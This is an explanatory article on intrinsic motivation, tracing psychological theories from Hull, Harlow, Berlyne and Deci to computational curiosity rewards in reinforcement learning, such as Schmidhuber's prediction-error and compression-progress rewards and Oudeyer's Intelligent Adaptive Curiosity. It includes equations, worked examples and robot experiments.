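# Intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning: definitions, origins and stability

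## Motivation in psychology and reward in reinforcement learning

Intrinsic motivation is the tendency to do something for its own sake, as when a child takes a clock apart or an adult spends the weekend on a crossword without being paid. Extrinsic motivation is the tendency to do something for what it brings, such as food, wages or a good grade. Psychologists drew the distinction in the middle of the twentieth century, largely from work on monkeys and rats. Since 1991 computer scientists have applied it to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Usually a designer ties the reward to a task, such as winning a game. An intrinsic reward instead depends on the agent's own learning or control. For example, the agent may receive it for encountering something surprising, getting better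 at predicting, or gaining influence over what happens next.

### Drive theory and its failures

*Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) outlines the drive theory of the American psychologist Clark Hull, the most influential account of motivation in the 1940s. In this theory, a body that lacks food or water has a physiological deficit, or "tissue need". This produces a primary drive, such as hunger or thirst, which energises behaviour. Any behaviour that reduces the drive grows stronger, so drive reduction is the reward from which the animal learns.

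Hull needed a second mechanism to explain behaviour with no visible link to a bodily need. A neutral stimulus that repeatedly comes just before a primary reward becomes rewarding itself, and psychologists call it a secondary reward. For example, an animal will work to hear a bell that has repeatedly preceded food. With both mechanisms, Hull could claim that all behaviour serves bodily needs, directly or through learned association. Engineers still like this scheme and use it, for example, in a robot that monitors its battery and receives reward when the charge rises.

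Real animals fitted it less well. In 1950 Harry Harlow reported that rhesus monkeys would work for hours at complicated mechanical puzzles, and learn to unlatch them without error, even though they got no food or water for it. According to Di Domenico and Ryan's *The Emerging Neuroscience of Intrinsic Motivation* (2017), Harlow coined the term "intrinsic motivation" for this behaviour. Other monkeys pressed a bar for the chance to look out of a window. Under certain conditions, hungry rats explored unfamiliar spaces when they could have eaten, and they crossed electrified grids to reach new ones. Reports of animals enduring pain or giving up food to explore date back to Nissen's work of 1930, according to *Beyond Reinforcement* (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019). Experimenters could also use the chance to explore, like food, as a reward when teaching an animal something else.

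Most psychologists rejected one possible defence of Hull, that exploration is a secondary reward, which animals come to enjoy because it tends to lead them to food. Singh, Lewis and colleagues give two reasons for this rejection in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. First, children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to experience the long series of pairings that such learning requires. Second, secondary rewards extinguish. An animal stops working for the sound of a bell if it rings often enough without food, whereas the opportunity to explore continues to motivate the animal without renewed pairing.

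The extinction result is the harder of the two for a Hullian to explain. A Hullian could argue that newborns feed many times a day and look around while feeding, so some pairing happens from the start. But this doesn't explain why the interest fails to fade later.

Both sides in this dispute agreed that exploration is useful. An animal that knows its surroundings forages better and escapes faster. They disagreed about why animals are motivated to explore. One side held that an animal learns during its lifetime that exploring leads to food, and the other that evolution had made exploring rewarding before the animal learned anything. Singh and colleagues judge that most of the evidence favours the evolutionary explanation.

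### Effectance, novelty and autonomy

The simplest way to save Hull's theory was to add more drives to his list. Harlow proposed a manipulation drive, and others proposed drives for exploration and for activity, the latter because animals would learn a task in order to run in a wheel. In 1959 Robert White argued that these additions would change the idea of a drive beyond recognition. The new drives don't come from a tissue need, and nothing satisfies them the way a meal ends hunger; exploring just tapers off. The most serious problem for Hull is that animals often act to increase these drives, by seeking novelty. Drive theory says that reducing a drive is rewarding, so if boredom is a falling exploratory drive, the theory implies that boredom is the reward for exploring.

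White proposed grouping exploration, manipulation and play under the term competence, meaning effective interaction with the environment. He called the corresponding urge effectance motivation, a need to have effects on the world that is active between episodes of hunger, danger and the like. He thought drive theory was incomplete rather than simply wrong. He did not specify how to measure competence, and formal models began to do so only in the 2000s.

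Daniel Berlyne examined more closely than most which features of an experience make it attractive. He proposed novelty, surprise, complexity, and incongruity (the failure of an experience to match expectation). In his account, as novelty increases, its rewarding effect grows at first, but an aversive effect also grows and eventually overtakes it. The most attractive situations therefore lie somewhere between the wholly familiar and the bewildering. Psychologists call this idea optimal incongruity and class it among optimal-level theories.

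An experiment by Dember, Earl and Paradise in 1957, which Barto describes, shows how such an optimum can move. They put rats, one at a time, into a figure-eight runway. One loop had horizontal stripes on its walls, which look much the same to a running rat from one moment to the next. The other had vertical stripes, which flicker past and make a more complex stimulus. Rats that began by preferring the horizontal loop later spent most of their time in the vertical one, and rats that began in the vertical loop rarely switched. To check that the rats did not simply prefer vertical lines, the experimenters ran a second version that paired horizontal stripes with plain walls. The rats moved towards the stripes, which were now the more complex choice.

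Dember and Earl explained the shift by habituation to complexity. An animal prefers stimuli a little more complex than those it is used to, and experience makes any given stimulus simpler for it, so the level of complexity it prefers keeps rising. The animal therefore remains motivated to explore even as the stimuli that attract it change.

Barto also cautions that learning from surprise does not make a learner curious, a point that applies to a good deal of later computational work. Many learning rules use surprise only in the sense that they adjust a prediction whenever it turns out wrong. Berlyne, by contrast, claimed that surprise engages the motivational system, so that the animal goes looking for it.

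Edward Deci and Richard Ryan built on the work of White and Richard deCharms. Their self-determination theory became the main framework for research on intrinsic motivation in people. In their 1985 account, intrinsic motivation rests on two psychological needs, competence and autonomy. Competence, the sense of growing mastery at something suitably difficult, is close to White's effectance. Autonomy is the sense that one's behaviour is one's own. This idea comes from deCharms, who in 1968 contrasted people who feel they are the origin of their actions with people who feel like pawns. He also guessed that payment could make people who felt like origins feel like pawns.

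### Paying people for what they already enjoy

Deci tested that guess in experiments published in 1971. The prevailing theories implied that intrinsic and extrinsic motivation add up, so people paid for an activity they like would do more of it, then return to their original level when the pay stopped. Deci predicted that they would fall below that level.

He had 24 participants assemble three-dimensional Soma puzzle pieces to match pictures, in three sessions at least a day apart. In the middle of each session, the experimenter left the room for eight minutes on a pretext. The participants could continue with the puzzles, read magazines or do as they pleased, while an observer secretly timed how long they spent on the puzzles. This "free-choice" measure became standard in the field. In the second session, one group received a dollar for every puzzle solved, while the control group was told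 nothing about money. In the third session, the experimenter told the paid group that the budget had run out.

Free-choice time fell in both groups between the first and third sessions. It fell further in the group that had been paid a dollar per puzzle, but the difference was only marginally significant. Ryan and colleagues, who work in the tradition that Deci founded, say that the study was too small and that a journal would very likely reject it today. In a companion experiment with the same design, Deci gave praise instead of money, and the praised group kept up its interest while the control group's declined.

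The case for the undermining effect therefore depends on later research. In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards*, Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) pooled 128 studies and measured effects in standard deviations. An effect of −0.40 means the average rewarded participant was 0.40 standard deviations below the average unrewarded one.

| Type of reward | Effect on free-choice time |
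|---|---|
| For engaging in the task | −0.40 |
| For completing it | −0.36 |
| For performing it well | −0.28 |
| Positive feedback | +0.33 |

When researchers asked people how interested they were, the negative effect was smaller, at −0.15 for rewards for engaging in the task and −0.17 for rewards for completing it. Deci and colleagues explain this pattern by saying that any reward can control a person, which harms autonomy, and can also show them that they did well, which supports competence. Pay for working on the puzzle mostly controls people, while praise mostly shows them that they did well. Paying people just for showing up at the experiment does neither, and it did not reduce intrinsic motivation in follow-up experiments that Deci published in 1972.

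Other psychologists read the same literature differently. In *The Debate About Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation*, Cameron and Pierce (1996) defended their meta-analysis of about 100 studies, which found that rewards did harm only under a narrow set of easily avoided conditions. Eisenberger and Cameron reached much the same conclusion in *Detrimental Effects of Reward*. Ryan and colleagues reply that the rival analyses contained wrong values and misclassified studies. Both sides have been defending their own results for decades, which is a reason to trust each a little less.

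The evidence is also limited in range. Nearly all of these experiments measure persistence at simple tasks such as puzzles or drawing, according to *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?*, and many of the participants were young children. The effect does not appear in every group studied. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* cites a review of 65 data sets from people with intellectual and developmental disabilities in which the mean effect did not differ from zero.

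In *The role of rewards in motivation*, Bardach and Murayama try to reconcile the camps by considering when rewards are given. Payment can get a bored student started, and the student may then find learning rewarding in itself. After that, further payment can interfere with motivation. They call for more research on whether motivation really shifts from external to internal rewards in this way. Present evidence suggests that expected payment, in money or goods, undermines people's motivation for tasks they already like. How far the effect extends beyond these cases is uncertain.

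Standard reinforcement learning assumes that rewards from different sources can be added together, an assumption Deci rejected. Reward is a single number at each moment, and nothing in the framework itself makes one reward weaken the effect of another.

### The elements of reinforcement learning

Time runs in discrete steps. At each step *t*, the agent is in a state *s*, a description of its situation, and chooses an action *a* using its policy, the rule that links states to actions. The environment then moves to a new state, and the reward function turns what the agent experiences into a reward *r*, the number the agent learns to maximise.

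The agent does not aim at the next reward alone. It tries to maximise the return, which is the total of future rewards, usually with a discount on the later ones:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 on the very next step counts in full, and the same reward on the third step counts for 0.81. A value function gives the return that the agent can expect from a state if it follows policy π from there on:

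$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,G_t \mid s_t = s\,\right]$$

For example, an agent might walk down a corridor of three rooms with food beyond the last, where eating gives a reward of 1 and nothing else gives any. The values of the rooms, which are the agent's predicted returns, are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Once the agent has learned these values, it can tell whether a step was good before it reaches the food, because walking from the first room to the second raises its predicted return. Many algorithms treat this rise as a reward.

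The learned values of the rooms are the counterpart of Hull's secondary reward, and they extinguish in the same way: if the food is removed and the agent keeps learning, the values of all three rooms fall to zero. The old argument about exploration can be restated precisely in these terms. If animals explored only because exploring predicts food, their interest would be part of the value function and would decay once the food stopped. Because their interest persists, it belongs in the reward function.

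In reinforcement learning theory, any bounded function from states to numbers can serve as the reward function. Barto regards this flexibility as an advantage, because a designer can reward surprise without changing the learning algorithm. Jürgen Schmidhuber made the same point in 1991, when he proposed implementing curiosity with the mechanism that already handled ordinary goals.

### Entropy and mutual information

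Novelty and surprise need numbers before a program can maximise them, and several definitions of intrinsic reward take theirs from information theory. The entropy of an uncertain quantity *X* measures how unpredictable it is, in bits:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. The mutual information between *X* and *Y* is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

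$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons, left or right, with equal probability, and a lamp then shows red or green. Nine times in ten, left gives red and right gives green; one time in ten, the colours swap. To someone who doesn't know which button the agent pressed, red and green are equally likely, so the lamp's colour has an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing the button reduces the entropy to about 0.47 bits, because one colour then has a 90% probability. The mutual information between button and colour is the difference, about 0.53 bits.

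If the wire is cut and the lamp changes colour at random, its entropy is still 1 bit, but the mutual information drops to zero. The disconnected lamp would therefore give as much reward as the working one to an agent rewarded for the lamp's entropy, and no reward to an agent rewarded for the mutual information.

### Internal, intrinsic and primary

Barto argues, as do Singh and colleagues, that the agent in reinforcement learning corresponds only to the part of an animal that learns from reward. The rest of the animal, including the stomach, the muscles and most of the brain, belongs to the agent's environment. Many readers have wrongly concluded that reward must be extrinsic, because textbook diagrams show it arriving from the environment and are easy to read as if the agent were a whole animal.

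When a rat eats, receptors respond to the food, other systems take account of how hungry the rat is, and neurons in the brain produce a reward signal. In 1971, Mollenauer showed that the rat's internal state affects its behaviour at once. Rats that had learned to run down an alley for food while hungry ran more slowly as soon as Mollenauer tested them well fed, before they could learn that food was now worth less to them. Singh and colleagues conclude more generally that every reward signal in an animal, whether for food or for a puzzle, originates inside the animal.

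Intrinsic motivation can also depend on things outside the body. Harlow's monkeys, for example, needed a puzzle. Both intrinsic and extrinsic rewards draw on information from inside and outside the body, so location cannot define intrinsic motivation, even though the word "intrinsic" strongly suggests it.

People also confuse intrinsic rewards with secondary ones. If bodily needs supply the primary rewards, curiosity seems to be learned from them, as Hull held. Singh and colleagues instead treat intrinsic rewards as primary, present from the start of the agent's life. Whatever predicts a primary reward, intrinsic or extrinsic, can become a secondary reward of the same kind, which gives four combinations: primary intrinsic, primary extrinsic, secondary intrinsic and secondary extrinsic.

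| | Primary reward | Secondary reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Extrinsic** | Food, to a hungry monkey | A bell that has often come before food |
| **Intrinsic** | Working at a new puzzle | The sight of a box that has often held new puzzles |

The signals behind all four arise inside the monkey.

Baldassarre (2019), in *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning*, separates the rows of the table by function. Extrinsic motivations lead an animal to material resources, or a robot to its user's goals, and the benefit is more or less immediate. Intrinsic motivations lead to knowledge and skills that become useful later. The two also differ in how they fade. Hunger goes away with a meal and returns when the body needs food again, while curiosity about a particular fact tends to go away for good once the animal has learned it, unless the animal forgets.

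If the test is how soon a behaviour proves useful, the difference between intrinsic and extrinsic reward is a matter of degree, and Singh and colleagues place the two on a continuum. For programs, a cruder test is enough: a reward is intrinsic if the reward rule computes it from the agent's own predictions, knowledge, skills or influence, whatever the task.

### Definition, origin and stability

Many different rules meet that criterion. Berlyne's surprise and White's effectance, for example, are different goals, and a program needs a specific formula. Defining intrinsic motivation therefore means choosing which quantity the reward function should compute and working out what an agent that maximised it would do.

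To the extent that psychologists have explained the origin of curiosity, they have attributed it to evolution. Rhesus monkeys, for example, are curious without anyone having written a reward function for them. For artificial agents, someone usually writes a reward function or sets up a search that ranks whole lifetimes by an explicit score, called a fitness function. The question of origin is whether motivation can also arise when agents only reproduce and die, and no one computes a score.

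Stability concerns what happens to a motivation after it arises. Dember's rats continued to prefer complexity, but the object of their preference changed, and Deci's participants seem to have lost some of their interest after a single paid session. An artificial agent's motivation could likewise weaken or shift to a different object as the agent learns, or over generations as its descendants' environment changes. An agent that can alter its own reward could change its motivation directly.

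## Curiosity as a reward for surprise and for learning progress, 1991 to 2007

Schmidhuber (1991), in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*, turned surprise into a reward that a program could compute. His system had a world model, a neural network that learned to predict what the system would sense next from what it had sensed and done so far. It also had a controller, which chose the actions and received a reward whenever the world model's prediction was wrong. In the simplest case the reward is proportional to the prediction error:

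$$r(t) = C \cdot \lVert \hat{x}(t+1) - x(t+1) \rVert$$

Here $\hat{x}(t+1)$ is the predicted observation, $x(t+1)$ is the actual one, and *C* is a constant. The controller learns to seek situations that the world model predicts badly. Those situations give the model new training examples, so its predictions there usually improve, the reward shrinks, and the controller moves on. Schmidhuber called this loss of reward "boredom".

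An extra output of the world model learned to estimate the size of the model's own error, and the controller acted to maximize that estimate. The system therefore sought surprises, as Berlyne had claimed animals do.

### The noise problem

The scheme works only if a large prediction error now means that the error will shrink as the agent learns. Schmidhuber himself called this assumption optimistic in *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements* (2005). Nobody can learn to predict the rolls of a fair die, so an agent that watches them keeps making errors and collecting reward. This noise problem, often called the noisy-TV problem after a screen full of static, returned decades later in agents with deep networks.

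The same thing happens even without randomness when the world model is too simple to capture a regularity, or when the agent's sensors miss the information that would explain what it sees. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) gives the example of a robot that runs fast into a wall. The bounce obeys the laws of mechanics, but the robot would need to know every physical property of its own body and of the wall to predict it. A robot rewarded for prediction error might therefore keep ramming the wall.

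One could try to avoid the problem by rewarding a moderate error, in line with Berlyne's idea that the most attractive situations lie between the familiar and the bewildering. Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, write this as a reward that peaks when the error *E* equals a chosen level *E*\*:

$$r = C_1\, e^{-C_2 (E - E^{*})^2}$$

They object that an engineer has to guess *E*\*, and that the right level probably differs from one activity to another. A more basic problem is that a biased coin whose prediction error happens to equal *E*\* would hold the agent's attention forever, so rewarding moderate error only changes which kind of noise traps the agent.

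### Reward for improvement

Schmidhuber's own repair, in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), was to reward the change in the error. He added a confidence module, a network that learns how large the world model's error tends to be in each situation. After every action the world model adjusts to what it has just observed, and the confidence module adjusts its estimate. The reward is the estimated error before the adjustment, *c*, minus the estimate after it, *c′*:

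$$r(t) = c(t) - c'(t)$$

The controller maximises the discounted sum of these rewards, which it receives only in situations where the model is currently improving. When it observes rolls of a die, the estimated error stops changing at a high level, so the reward falls to zero. The reward is also zero for something the model has mastered, because the estimated error has settled at a low level.

In a second version, a network learned to predict how much the world model's output would change as a result of learning, and the size of the predicted change was the reward. Random outcomes shift the model's prediction sometimes up and sometimes down. A slow-learning network averages these shifts and learns to predict almost no change.

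Schmidhuber reported a test of a curious agent in a simulated world of 100 states, where some of the environment's reactions were random and others were deterministic. The agent's error on the deterministic reactions fell up to ten times faster than that of an agent exploring at random, because it soon concentrated on the states where it could improve. The test shows that directed exploration can speed up learning in a toy world, but because the only comparison was with random exploration, it doesn't measure how much better learning progress is than prediction error as a reward.

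### An example with three lights

Suppose an agent can watch any of three lights, each of which is either on or off at every tick of a clock. The constant light is always on. The coin light is on or off according to a fair coin flip at each tick. The pattern light repeats a fixed ten-tick sequence that the agent doesn't know at first.

The agent guesses at random where it knows nothing, so at first it expects to get half its predictions wrong on all three lights, an error of 0.50. It learns the constant light in one visit. It memorises two more of the ten positions on each visit to the pattern light. After the first visit, it still guesses at eight positions and expects to get half of those wrong, so its error is 0.40.

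In the table, the prediction-error reward is the agent's error when it arrives at a light. The learning-progress reward is that error minus the agent's error when it leaves. Visits are counted separately for each light.

| Visit | Constant: error | Constant: progress | Coin: error | Coin: progress | Pattern: error | Pattern: progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
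| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One agent maximises prediction error and another maximises learning progress. Each tries every light once before it starts to choose. The first agent's expected error is then 0 for the constant light, 0.40 for the pattern light and 0.50 for the coin light. It chooses the coin light every time from then on, so it never learns more than two of the ten positions in the pattern.

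The progress-seeker expects each light to give the same reward as last time. It returns to the constant light, which gave 0.50, and this time gets nothing. It then moves to the pattern light and gets 0.10 on each of four more visits, but nothing on the next because it has learned the whole sequence. It now has no reason to return to the coin light or to prefer any other light, so in a world this small its motivation runs out.

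### Compression progress

Schmidhuber later restated learning progress in terms of data compression. A program can store data in fewer bits if it has found a regularity in them. For example, a plain record of 1,000 ticks takes 1,000 bits. For the pattern light, a program can store the ten-tick sequence once, with a short instruction to repeat it 100 times. A program can't reliably shorten the record for the coin light.

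Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, proposed an agent that keeps its entire history of actions and observations and constantly tries to compress it better. Its intrinsic reward is the number of bits it saves. If *L* is the length of the compressed history *h*, then

$$r = L_{\text{old}}(h) - L_{\text{new}}(h)$$

The length *L* should include the size of the compressor itself. Otherwise a compressor could score perfectly by storing a copy of the whole history without finding any regularity in it. The old and new compressors must also compress the same history, as Schmidhuber (2010) states explicitly in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*. An agent can earn this reward by finding new data or a better explanation of data it already has.

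Compression captures regularities that an ordinary statistical predictor would miss. A predictor that sees only the previous few digits of π will do no better than guessing the next one, yet a very short program generates all of them. An agent able to search for programs could make progress on π, where the simpler agent would treat the digits as noise. No general method can find the shortest program for any given data, so every working system measures progress relative to its own limited compressor.

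Schmidhuber drew a theory of taste from this. He equated the beauty of something, for a given observer, with how few bits the observer needs to encode it. He defined how interesting it is as the rate at which its beauty increases while the observer learns:

$$I(D, t) = \frac{\partial B(D, t)}{\partial t}$$

*B* is the beauty of the data *D*, so a thing can be both beautiful and boring. A listener has nothing more to learn from a song just heard ten times in a row, and may not yet be able to learn anything from one whose rhythm and harmony are wholly unfamiliar. An agent gets bored in the dark, where its data are perfectly compressible, and also in front of static, where they are incompressible. Schmidhuber's theory does not need the ideal ratio of order to complexity that earlier theories of aesthetics had looked for, because the most interesting object depends on what the observer already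 knows and how it learns.

He extended the account to science, art and jokes. He supported these extensions with examples, and "learnable by this observer" is vague enough to fit most tastes after the fact. The idea is more precise as a reward function, because a program can count the bits it saves.

### Why progress is hard to measure

In practice, an agent has to estimate its progress from limited data. Testing two compressors on all the data from its lifetime takes more computation as the lifetime grows, and according to Schmidhuber, the systems built by 2010 checked only parts of the history.

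Another difficulty is that random variation in the error can look like learning. Suppose the agent in the example measures its error on the coin light over ten ticks per visit. About 41% of the time, its share of wrong guesses will be at least 0.10 lower than on the previous visit. A drop of 0.10 earns the agent as much reward as real learning on the pattern light. Averaging over more ticks reduces these false alarms, but the agent then takes longer to notice that it has started or stopped learning.

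Schmidhuber's method compares the model just before and just after a single experience. Oudeyer and colleagues point out that this suits only models that learn slowly. After seeing a coin land heads, a model that memorises each example will predict heads for that example, so its measured error drops to zero even though it has learned nothing about the next toss.

Comparing errors over time regardless of what the agent is doing fails in another way. Oudeyer and Kaplan imagine a robot that tries to predict the movement of a leaf in the wind, then turns to a white wall and predicts whether its colour will change. The robot's error falls sharply, which counts as progress under this measure. The robot would therefore learn to earn reward by switching from hard activities to easy ones. To avoid this, it has to compare its performance with earlier performance on the same kind of activity, but it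 doesn't know in advance what kinds of activity there are.

### Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity

Oudeyer and colleagues designed an algorithm, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity (IAC), that sorts experience into kinds as the robot goes along. It works as follows:

1. The robot stores each experience as an example, made up of what it sensed, what it did and what it sensed next.
2. All examples start in one region. When a region contains too many examples, IAC cuts it in two at some value of one sensor or motor setting. It picks the cut that makes the outcomes within each part as similar as possible, by minimising their variance weighted by the number of examples.
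3. Each region has its own predictor, which learns only from the examples in that region. In the experiments, the predictor found the most similar stored examples and used their outcomes.
4. After each action, IAC adds the squared prediction error to the list for the region in which the action fell. When a region splits, both parts inherit its list.
5. IAC computes each region's progress as its average error some time ago minus its average error now.
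6. The robot generates a set of possible actions, looks up the region of each, and takes the one whose region shows the most progress. Some of the time, typically 35%, it acts at random instead.

The calculation in step 5 is

$$LP_R = \langle e_R(t-\tau)\rangle - \langle e_R(t)\rangle$$

where $e_R$ is the prediction error in region *R* and the angle brackets stand for an average over roughly the last 25 predictions. The delay τ is typically 15. Time *t* counts only predictions made in that region, so the robot can leave an activity and resume the comparison when it comes back.

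The random actions in step 6 keep adding examples to regions that the robot would otherwise ignore. Without them, a region that mixed noise with something learnable might never split, and the robot would miss the learnable part. This form of IAC maximises only the progress it expects from the next action, not the long-run return. Oudeyer and colleagues chose this simplification so they could attribute the robot's behaviour to the reward rather than to a complicated learning algorithm.

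They first tried IAC on a simulated two-wheeled robot that could make sounds of different pitches near a toy. The robot had to predict its distance from the toy. Sounds in one pitch range made the toy move at random. Sounds in another made it jump to the robot, so the distance was always close to zero. Sounds in the remaining range made the toy stand still, so the distance depended on how the robot drove its wheels.

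For about 250 steps, the robot produced all kinds of sounds. It then concentrated on the sounds that made the toy jump to it, the easy case, and later on the sounds that stopped the toy. It rarely made the sounds that caused the toy to move at random. IAC made its first split by pitch, although nobody had told the robot that pitch mattered more than wheel speed.

Oudeyer and colleagues also compared IAC with random action and with an otherwise identical robot that chose the action with the largest expected error. They tested how well each robot could predict the distance when the toy stood still. For about the first 3,000 actions, IAC did worse than random action because it was occupied with the easy sounds. It then overtook both. Over 100 repetitions, it reached its final accuracy about 2.6 times sooner than random action did, and that accuracy was higher. The error-seeking robot spent its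 time on situations in which it could learn nothing. This comparison tests the two reward rules more directly than Schmidhuber's 1991 experiment.

### The Playground Experiment

In the Playground Experiment, Oudeyer and colleagues put a Sony AIBO, a robot dog, on a baby's play mat with toys it could see, bite or bash. The robot could not walk, but it could turn its head, bash with a leg, and crouch and bite, and it chose settings such as the angle and strength of a bash. Its sensors detected whether an object was in view, whether something was in its mouth and whether something was swinging in front of it. It had no built-in knowledge that biting works only when it faces a toy it can bite.

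In the run that they describe in detail, the robot went through these stages:

- It acted at random, and almost never bit or bashed anything successfully.
- It stopped biting and bashing and only moved its head.
- It bit in all directions, without aiming at the toy.
- It bashed in all directions, also without aiming.
- It looked around one of the toys, as the toy moved in and out of view.
- It bit the toy that it could bite, often successfully.
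- It bashed the toy that it could bash, again often successfully.

The order roughly follows the number of settings involved: two for looking, three for biting and four for bashing.

A run on the physical robot took hours, so the team repeated it only several times. To get more data, they recorded several thousand of the robot's actions, trained a simulation of the play mat on the recordings, and ran IAC in the simulation 200 times. In 34% of those runs, the robot first concentrated on looking, and later went from unaimed to aimed biting and from unaimed to aimed bashing, in either order. The robot went through a period of repeatedly biting the toy successfully in all 200 runs, and a period of repeatedly bashing it successfully in 78%. Some runs went quite differently, such as one in which the robot concentrated on bashing before biting.

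Nobody rewarded the robot for biting or bashing, so the experiment supports the claim that learning progress alone can produce an ordered sequence of skills. However, the designers supplied the biting and bashing movements, a sensor for each kind of success, and toys that came to rest after every action. The robot learned where to aim and in what order to practise. All 200 runs used IAC, so they can't show whether another curiosity reward would have produced a similar order.

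### Oudeyer and Kaplan's typology

By the mid-2000s there were enough such rewards that Oudeyer and Kaplan proposed a general definition and a classification. They started from Berlyne's "collative variables", properties such as novelty, surprise and complexity that depend on comparing pieces of information, because they thought that defining intrinsic motivation as doing something for its own sake risks being circular.

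In their definition, a motivation is intrinsic if it depends mainly on such comparisons and not on what the information means. A reward for unexpected readings is intrinsic because its formula is the same whether the readings come from a camera, a thermometer or a battery gauge. The formula for rewarding a full battery works only if a particular channel carries the battery level, so that reward is not intrinsic. For the same reason, hunger is not intrinsic, even though it arises inside the body.

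They divide intrinsic rewards by what the agent compares:

| Class | What the agent compares | Example of a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-based | What it expected and what it observed | $C \cdot E(t)$ for prediction error, or $\langle E(t-\theta)\rangle - \langle E(t)\rangle$ for learning progress |
| Competence-based | A goal it set itself and the result it achieved | $C \cdot (d_g(t-\theta) - d_g(t))$, where $d_g$ is how far it ended up from goal *g* |
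| Morphological | Several sensor or motor channels at the same time | $C \cdot \sum_{i,j} 1/d(X_i, X_j)$, where *d* is the distance between two channels |

Knowledge and competence do not always occur together. For example, someone may predict accurately where a tennis ball will land but be unable to return it. Few researchers had tried competence-based rewards when Oudeyer and Kaplan wrote.

The morphological example rewards an agent for situations in which many of its channels vary together. The distance between two channels is the uncertainty left in each once the other is known, divided by their total uncertainty:

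$$d(X,Y) = \frac{H(X \mid Y) + H(Y \mid X)}{H(X,Y)}$$

For the button and the lamp in the earlier example, which agree nine times in ten, the distance is about 0.64. If someone cuts the wire, the distance rises to 1, the maximum. This reward doesn't depend on what the agent has learned, so it typically stays the same however often the agent presses the button. Knowledge-based and competence-based rewards usually change as the agent learns.

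The definition includes some motivations that few people would call curiosity. For example, Oudeyer and Kaplan include a reward of *C*/*E*(*t*), which is largest when the agent predicts perfectly. An agent with this reward would stay in Schmidhuber's dark room. Because the definition covers a preference for familiar things as well as for new ones, a reward can be intrinsic without producing any exploration.

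A designer can also reintroduce meaning by choosing which sensors the reward uses. Oudeyer and Kaplan allow the reward to use only some of the agent's sensors, and those can include a face detector. If a designer computes surprise from the face detector alone, the robot will be curious only about faces, even though the formula still takes no account of what the signals mean.

### Learning progress in people

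Oudeyer has also applied the learning progress hypothesis to people, proposing that curiosity and learning reinforce each other. Experiments support the claim that curiosity improves learning and memory. The hypothesis's distinctive claim is that making progress is what makes people curious.

In 2008, Schmidhuber's evidence for that claim was mostly anecdotal. While teaching himself to juggle three balls in front of a mirror, he noticed that he grinned whenever he improved, and his small daughter grinned in the same way when she first stood up. The best experimental result he cited was by Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi, who in 2005 measured how much each part of a scene would change an observer's beliefs. This measure, a form of information gain, predicted some patterns in people's gaze better than certain earlier models did. Information gain resembles learning progress, but directing one's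 gaze is very different from choosing what to study or practise.

The theory also fits the rats that moved on to more complex runways and infants' boredom with toys they have mastered. But both findings also fit the older idea that animals prefer things slightly more complex than those they are used to. The two theories make different predictions about things that are complex and impossible to learn. If learning progress drives curiosity, people should abandon such things once they stop improving, even if the complexity would otherwise suit them.

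Schmidhuber proposed an experiment in which people would try to predict sequences of events with hidden patterns of varying difficulty, rating how rewarding they found the task as they went. According to his theory, the ratings should peak when predictions improve fastest, and fall to zero when predictions become perfect or stop improving.

### Whether past progress predicts future progress

An agent can measure its learning progress only after it has learned, but it has to choose what to study beforehand. IAC assumes that error will keep falling in a region where it has been falling. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) examines when this kind of assumption is justified.

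An agent could instead train a network to predict its progress, but they list several obstacles. What the network must predict keeps changing, because whatever the agent learns stops being interesting. Training examples are slow to collect, since it may take a whole round of learning to find out how much progress a task allows. It is also hard to tell which of the many pieces of data in a round produced the improvement.

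So they ask what an agent can infer from the record of its progress alone. They treat the agent's stored experience and a new object as a single string of bits, and consider a search for shorter descriptions of it using more and more complex models. From time to time the search finds a model that saves space. Suppose the last such model had a complexity of *m* bits, and the search has since reached complexity *t* without another saving. Herrmann and Schmidhuber prove that the probability of any further saving is roughly

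$$p \approx 2^{-(t-m)}$$

If the last saving came at 40 bits and the search has reached 50, the probability of another saving is about one in a thousand, ignoring a correction that depends on the length of the string. The proof counts the strings whose shortest description has a given length, and shows that their number halves with each additional bit of complexity at which the last saving occurs. Strings that allow another saving after a long gap exist, but they are rare.

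The result depends on which strings are likely to occur. The formula holds if short strings are more likely than long ones, and also if strings with short descriptions are more likely than others. In the second case the agent can expect more progress, by a factor that grows with the square of the amount of compression still possible. If strings that take a long time to compute are unlikely, the probability of further progress is close to zero, because a quick search would already have found any shorter description.

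Herrmann and Schmidhuber checked the theory by running every program up to a certain length, for up to 100,000 steps each, in three simple computing systems. The systems had about 120 million, 34 million and 2.3 billion such programs. In all three, the longer it had been since the last saving, the less progress remained on average. Strings that are quick to compute left more room for progress than the theory suggested.

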